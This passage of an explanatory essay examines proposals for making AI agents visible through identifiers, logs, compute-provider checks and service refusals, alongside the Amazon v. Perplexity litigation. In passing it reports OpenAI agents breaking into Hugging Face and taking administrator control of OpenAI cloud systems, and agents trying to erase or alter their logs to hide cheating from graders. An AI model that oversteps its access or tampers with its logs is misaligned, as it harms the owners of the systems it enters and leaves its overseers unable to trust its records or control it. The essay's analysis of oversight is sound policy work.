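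Neither company could have established this from its own records alone. Hugging Face had a detailed log of what the agents did but did not know who was running them, and OpenAI, which was running them, did not yet know that they were responsible for this break-in. The incident strongly supports having both deployers and service providers keep logs. It is weaker evidence that logs will identify an attacker in general, because the match depended on OpenAI investigating and contacting Hugging Face, and a criminal running the same agents would have done neither.

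After the breach, Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials mentioned in the log from leaving the company.

The other problem is that agents may tamper with their logs. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, also reports tampering attempts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. AI laboratories also use a second model to review some agents' actions before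 they take effect, but OpenAI was not using all of its usual safeguards in the tests that led to the breach.

### When a record of the agent is a record of the user

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping these records. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent does what its user would otherwise have done, information about the agent may amount to information about the user. The flight agent's log would show where and when the traveller is going, and might include an email explaining that the trip is for medical treatment. The doctor who wrote the email would also appear in the log without having agreed to it.

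Agents may also be easier to watch than people. Someone who books a flight, writes to a doctor and moves money leaves records with three organisations. If one agent does all three, its deployer can see all of this activity. Chan and colleagues warn that deployers or governments could abuse this access for unjustified surveillance. Compute providers pose a related danger when users run their own agents.

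Deployers already compete on privacy. Some promise business customers that they will not train AI on their data, and some let customers delete stored logs. Some customers could obtain a service without logging and also turn off its safety filters. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR also limit logging, since an agent's log may count as personal data.

Chan and colleagues reply that deployers should collect only as much as the risk of the activity justifies. They also suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the records. Their most detailed suggestion is to limit the granularity and quantity of the information others can access once a deployer has collected it. Granularity is the amount of detail in the records, which can be aggregated into statistics, de-identified, or identifiable. Quantity is how many records a party may see. It might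 see all of them, only those that match an approved search, or only specified records for which it has given a compelling reason. Combining the two gives nine kinds of access. In the table below, the entries on large traders and on a named suspect follow cases in the paper, and the others are illustrations.

| | All records | Approved searches | Specified records on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggregated** | A government sees total agent spending by industry | A researcher counts rejections by hiring agents | A regulator gets one company's rejection rate |
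| **De-identified** | A safety institute gets every log with the names removed | A researcher searches for a known malfunction | An investigator gets the log of one failed booking |
| **Identifiable** | A regulator receives reports on all large traders | Police look up everyone whose agent ordered a listed poison | Police get a named suspect's logs after a third party approves |

The large-trader entry refers to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. The CFTC collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. Without names, a trader could hide a large position by splitting it among several brokers. A user could split a job among several deployers in the same way, so the comparison is a good argument for identifiable records in some cases.

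The CFTC example also shows that the grid does not cover whose records go into the system, which may matter more for privacy than who can search them later. The CFTC has standing access to identifiable reports, which sounds like the most intrusive of the nine kinds, but the size threshold excludes small traders. The grid also does not cover how long the records last.

The rows also overlap. A log of someone's inbox may identify its owner even after the deployer removes the name. Statistics can identify people too, which is why "Visibility into AI Agents" mentions differential privacy. This method adds random noise to a statistic, so that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, written e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but a less accurate statistic. For agents, the guarantee would need to cover all of a user's records together,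 since one user's agent might generate thousands.

The hardest question is who decides what access is necessary. Chan and colleagues want each party to have only the access it needs for its legitimate objectives, and suggest that a third-party adjudicator could approve requests for identifiable records about particular users. They do not say who would appoint the adjudicator or set the limits on standing access like the CFTC's.

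If the deployer decides which records outsiders can see, it controls the scrutiny of its own conduct. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded July 19, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control over part of the company's own cloud systems.

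## Agents that users run themselves

Identifiers, monitors and logs work best when a deployer handles the agent's traffic. A user can run an agent without a deployer by downloading an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) and adding free scaffolding. If the traveller runs such an agent on a home computer, no single company sees everything it does for the trip.

A user who runs their own agent can remove the code that adds an identifier, switch off a monitor, and edit or delete the only complete log. Many users would not want to. For example, a hospital might run its own agent to keep patients' data in the building, and log everything the agent does for its auditors. The measures can still help users who want them, but they no longer provide a check on the user.

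Chan and colleagues also describe an in-between case, in which a user builds an agent from several deployers' systems. Each deployer sees only its own part, which may look too minor to justify an identifier or a log. Someone could also split an agent across deployers to avoid detection.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That is still true in a narrow sense, since the strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of which lets people download its best models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind.

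Most jobs don't need the best model, though. Agents that people run at home lag the leading closed models by some months. In December 2026, they can do roughly what those models could do earlier in the year, far more than any agent could do when the paper came out. That is enough to book flights, and probably to run a scam. The lag is more useful for rare and dangerous abilities. If a new closed model is very good at breaking into computer networks, its deployer has some months to see how people use that ability before anyone can run a comparable model privately.

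The AI Agent Index offers some support for starting with deployers. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they indexed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three companies supply the models behind most of the commercial market. But the Index doesn't cover people who run agents at home, so it provides little evidence about the users who most want to avoid being seen.

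### What compute providers could notice

Running thousands of agents takes much more hardware than the little needed for one, and most businesses rent computing power from cloud companies. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that compute providers look for large deployments, work out whether they involve agents, and ask the customer for proof of visibility measures.

Working out whether a customer is running agents may be the hardest part. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but it can rarely tell from those figures alone whether the chips are running 5,000 sales agents or a translation service. Looking at the customer's data would defeat one of the main reasons for running a model privately.

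It is easier to find out who the customer is. The paper cites a proposal called *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published in 2023. Heim also co-wrote "Visibility into AI Agents". Egan and Heim want the US government to make cloud companies verify the identity of any customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power, as banks do in their know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered only developers of the most advanced models. They argue that this is more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can suspend a customer's access at any time.

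In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower scheme that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. The identity checks were based on an executive order of January 2021, and the reports were based on another of October 2023. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports. He left the 2021 order in place, but the full scheme that Egan and Heim proposed has not become American law.

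Even if it had, it would miss most self-run agents, because it targets the training of new models, which takes far more computing power than running a few copies of an existing one. The 2023 order set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An agent that processed 1,000 tokens a second nonstop would use about 6 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so about 16,000 such agents would have to run all year to reach the threshold.

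A scammer with 20 agents would fall far below that level. A threshold low enough to catch 20 agents would also catch many ordinary cloud customers, and it would still miss anyone who owned the hardware.

### Services that refuse unidentified agents

An agent has to use other people's systems to buy, book or pay for anything, wherever it runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that tool and service providers could refuse agents without identifiers. A bank, for example, might accept only agents that come from deployers it trusts and whose identifiers confirm that the agents may make payments. Users who run their own agents would then have a reason to add identifiers, even though nobody could force them to.

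"Visibility into AI Agents" acknowledges that an agent can get around this by using the ordinary website, as a person would, instead of the API. It expresses hope that many users will still prefer APIs because they are more convenient and efficient. That is less reassuring now that some of the best-known agents work through a browser.

For risky actions, a service could instead require proof that a human is involved, through an identity check or a test like a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Chan and colleagues warn that agents might forge or steal identity documents, and that any test has to keep working as agents improve. They also leave open how people could prove they are human without revealing who they are.

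A person can pass the check and then hand over to an agent, so the agent may not need to forge anything. People already do this when they log in to an online shop and ask an AI browser to buy something. A check works better at the moment of the risky action, such as when a bank asks a customer to approve a payment on their phone. The approval shows that a person agreed to the payment, which is usually what the bank needs to know, though an agent may still have been involved.

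### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant that can find and buy products. Perplexity's servers determine the assistant's next step, so users don't fully run the agent themselves. But the browser runs on the user's own computer, so the dispute over it is a good test of whether a website can require agents to identify themselves.

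Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves, for example through a user-agent string, and limit them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet used customers' accounts without identifying itself and that Amazon could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's. Amazon also alleged that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

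Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines and accept it if those businesses refuse. It also argues that website owners are best placed to protect the public from malfunctioning agents. Perplexity replies that an agent has the same permissions as its user (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). It also says that login details stay on the user's device, and accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising. Amazon has rival products, including Rufus, an AI assistant that recommends items and manages shopping carts.

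Amazon has a point, because a shop that cannot recognise an agent will struggle to investigate when one orders the wrong thing. But Perplexity also had reason to refuse to add the user-agent string. Amazon had told the company before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed in the store, and the string would have let Amazon block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. This is a weakness in the paper's plan, which relies on access as the reward for identification. If a service will use the identifier to shut an agent out, the developer has a good reason to leave it off.

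On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The court thought Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity needed permission from Amazon as well as from the customer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

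Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Violations can lead to criminal charges as well as lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and three other organisations in filing a brief that supported Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) first argues that Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser fetched the pages and Perplexity's servers communicated only with the user's computer.

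The brief also argues that most of Amazon's pages are public, and that in an earlier case about LinkedIn profiles the Ninth Circuit held that the idea of access "without authorization" does not apply to public websites. In EFF's view, a public page is still public when the visitor is logged in. This argument is persuasive for browsing and comparing prices, but weaker for a customer's past orders, which are behind a login.

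### What the court decided and what followed

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then communicates with Amazon. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court read that word to mean a person and considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced".

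The court worried that Amazon's reading could criminalize people for simply using an AI browser. It rejected the claim under California's anti-hacking law for much the same reason. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because the alleged harms included the possibility that the assistant would not choose the best product or price, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

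The decision concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case continued. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The result might be different for an agent with more autonomy or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The court also left Amazon free to bring other claims and to regulate access through its terms of service.

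Even so, the reasoning gives developers an incentive to route an agent's traffic through the user's own computer, which makes it especially hard for a website to tell that traffic apart from a person's. The developer of a fully self-run agent would presumably be in an even stronger position than Perplexity, because the developer's servers play no part in the shopping.

In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users, since the court treats them as the people who accessed the site. He worries that ordinary people may break rules they have never read if websites can enforce any restriction in their terms, but he also thinks websites need some power to keep out visitors they have clearly refused.

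On September 10 the court refused Amazon's request to rehear the case, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that.

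The contract claims are a serious threat to Perplexity. In the LinkedIn case, hiQ Labs won its CFAA argument in the Ninth Circuit but later lost on contract. Ropes & Gray note that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

In September, without waiting for the courts, Amazon also began to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

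The Muse block shows that a large website can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself. It is weaker evidence about agents that users run themselves, because Amazon could study one product with many users and knew which company to contact. A website has neither advantage with an agent that one person has put together at home.

### Who would gain power

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these substitutes, if they worked well, would give a few companies a lot of power. A handful of compute providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. The providers might infer sensitive information about users, and attackers could steal it if security was poor.

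If banks and booking sites refused unapproved agents, people who needed those services would have to use an approved deployer, even if it kept excessive logs or its agents worked badly in their language. A government might demand those logs, or large deployers might influence the rules in their own favor. Since nearly all of the indexed products already rely on three model families, an approval scheme could easily strengthen the leading companies. It would also increase the damage if one of those families had a serious flaw.

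Amazon runs one of the largest online shops and one of the largest cloud businesses, and it makes AI shopping assistants. Under the paper's two substitutes, it could both ask its cloud customers for proof of visibility measures and refuse its competitors' agents at its shop.

EFF makes a related argument about competition. Companies have used the CFAA for decades against price comparison tools, and a rule that let websites forbid any tool they disliked could also affect password managers and screen readers for blind users. The brief describes two investigations that relied on automated tools. ProPublica journalists used a program that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers sent automated enquiries to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16 percent less likely to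 be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

Compulsory identifiers would cause a problem in cases like these. If ProPublica's program had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it different results from those customers saw. A rule that made every agent visible to websites could therefore make websites harder to investigate. An exemption for researchers might help, but only if the website could not tell who was using it.

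### Voluntary standards and other replies

Chan and colleagues offer several ways to reduce these dangers, beginning with voluntary standards, which would let companies and users find out where visibility measures are worth having before they become law. They accept that such standards would not reveal malicious users. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests a further limit. A common format for identifiers would not have settled it, because the two companies disagreed about whether the agent should be in Amazon's store at all.

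The paper also proposes open-source tools that let people add identifiers to their own agents, with independent bodies to certify them. The proposal follows the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates for HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol. A website's software proves that it controls the site's address, for example by placing a file there that Let's Encrypt has specified, and receives a certificate automatically. Before such services existed, the cost and trouble of getting a certificate put off many owners of small websites.

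A similar service for agents would answer part of the objection about power, because nobody would need a large deployer to get a valid identifier. But a basic Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that its holder controls a web address, and scammers can easily get one. A free agent certificate would be just as easy to get unless the certifier checked the user's identity, and those checks would bring back much of the cost and loss of privacy. Websites would also have to accept the certificate. Browsers treat a Let's Encrypt certificate much like a paid one, but Amazon could recognise a certified agent and still refuse to serve it.

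Limiting the requirement to high-risk tools seems more promising. Chan and colleagues suggest giving priority to scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and to business uses over personal ones. A laboratory that makes DNA to order has good reason to know its customers whether or not they use agents, and few people would lose access to everyday services if it refused anonymous orders. Rules for large businesses could also cover the hiring agent, but they would do little about scams, which mostly rely on ordinary telephones, email and payments.

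The remaining suggestion is to let users run agents without identifiers, but to consider what precautions they took if an agent causes harm. For example, a court might reduce the liability of a user who had kept proper logs. The paper cites US health privacy rules, under which complying with certain standards can reduce fines or audits. It also cites a 2023 US cybersecurity strategy that proposed shielding companies from some lawsuits if they followed good practice.

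This approach avoids giving cloud companies or websites a veto, and the Ninth Circuit's decision may make it more attractive to users. If courts treat users as acting through their agents, users have more to gain from records showing that they took reasonable care. This incentive is strongest for businesses, which have money to lose and are easy to find, and has almost no effect on people who expect never to be identified.
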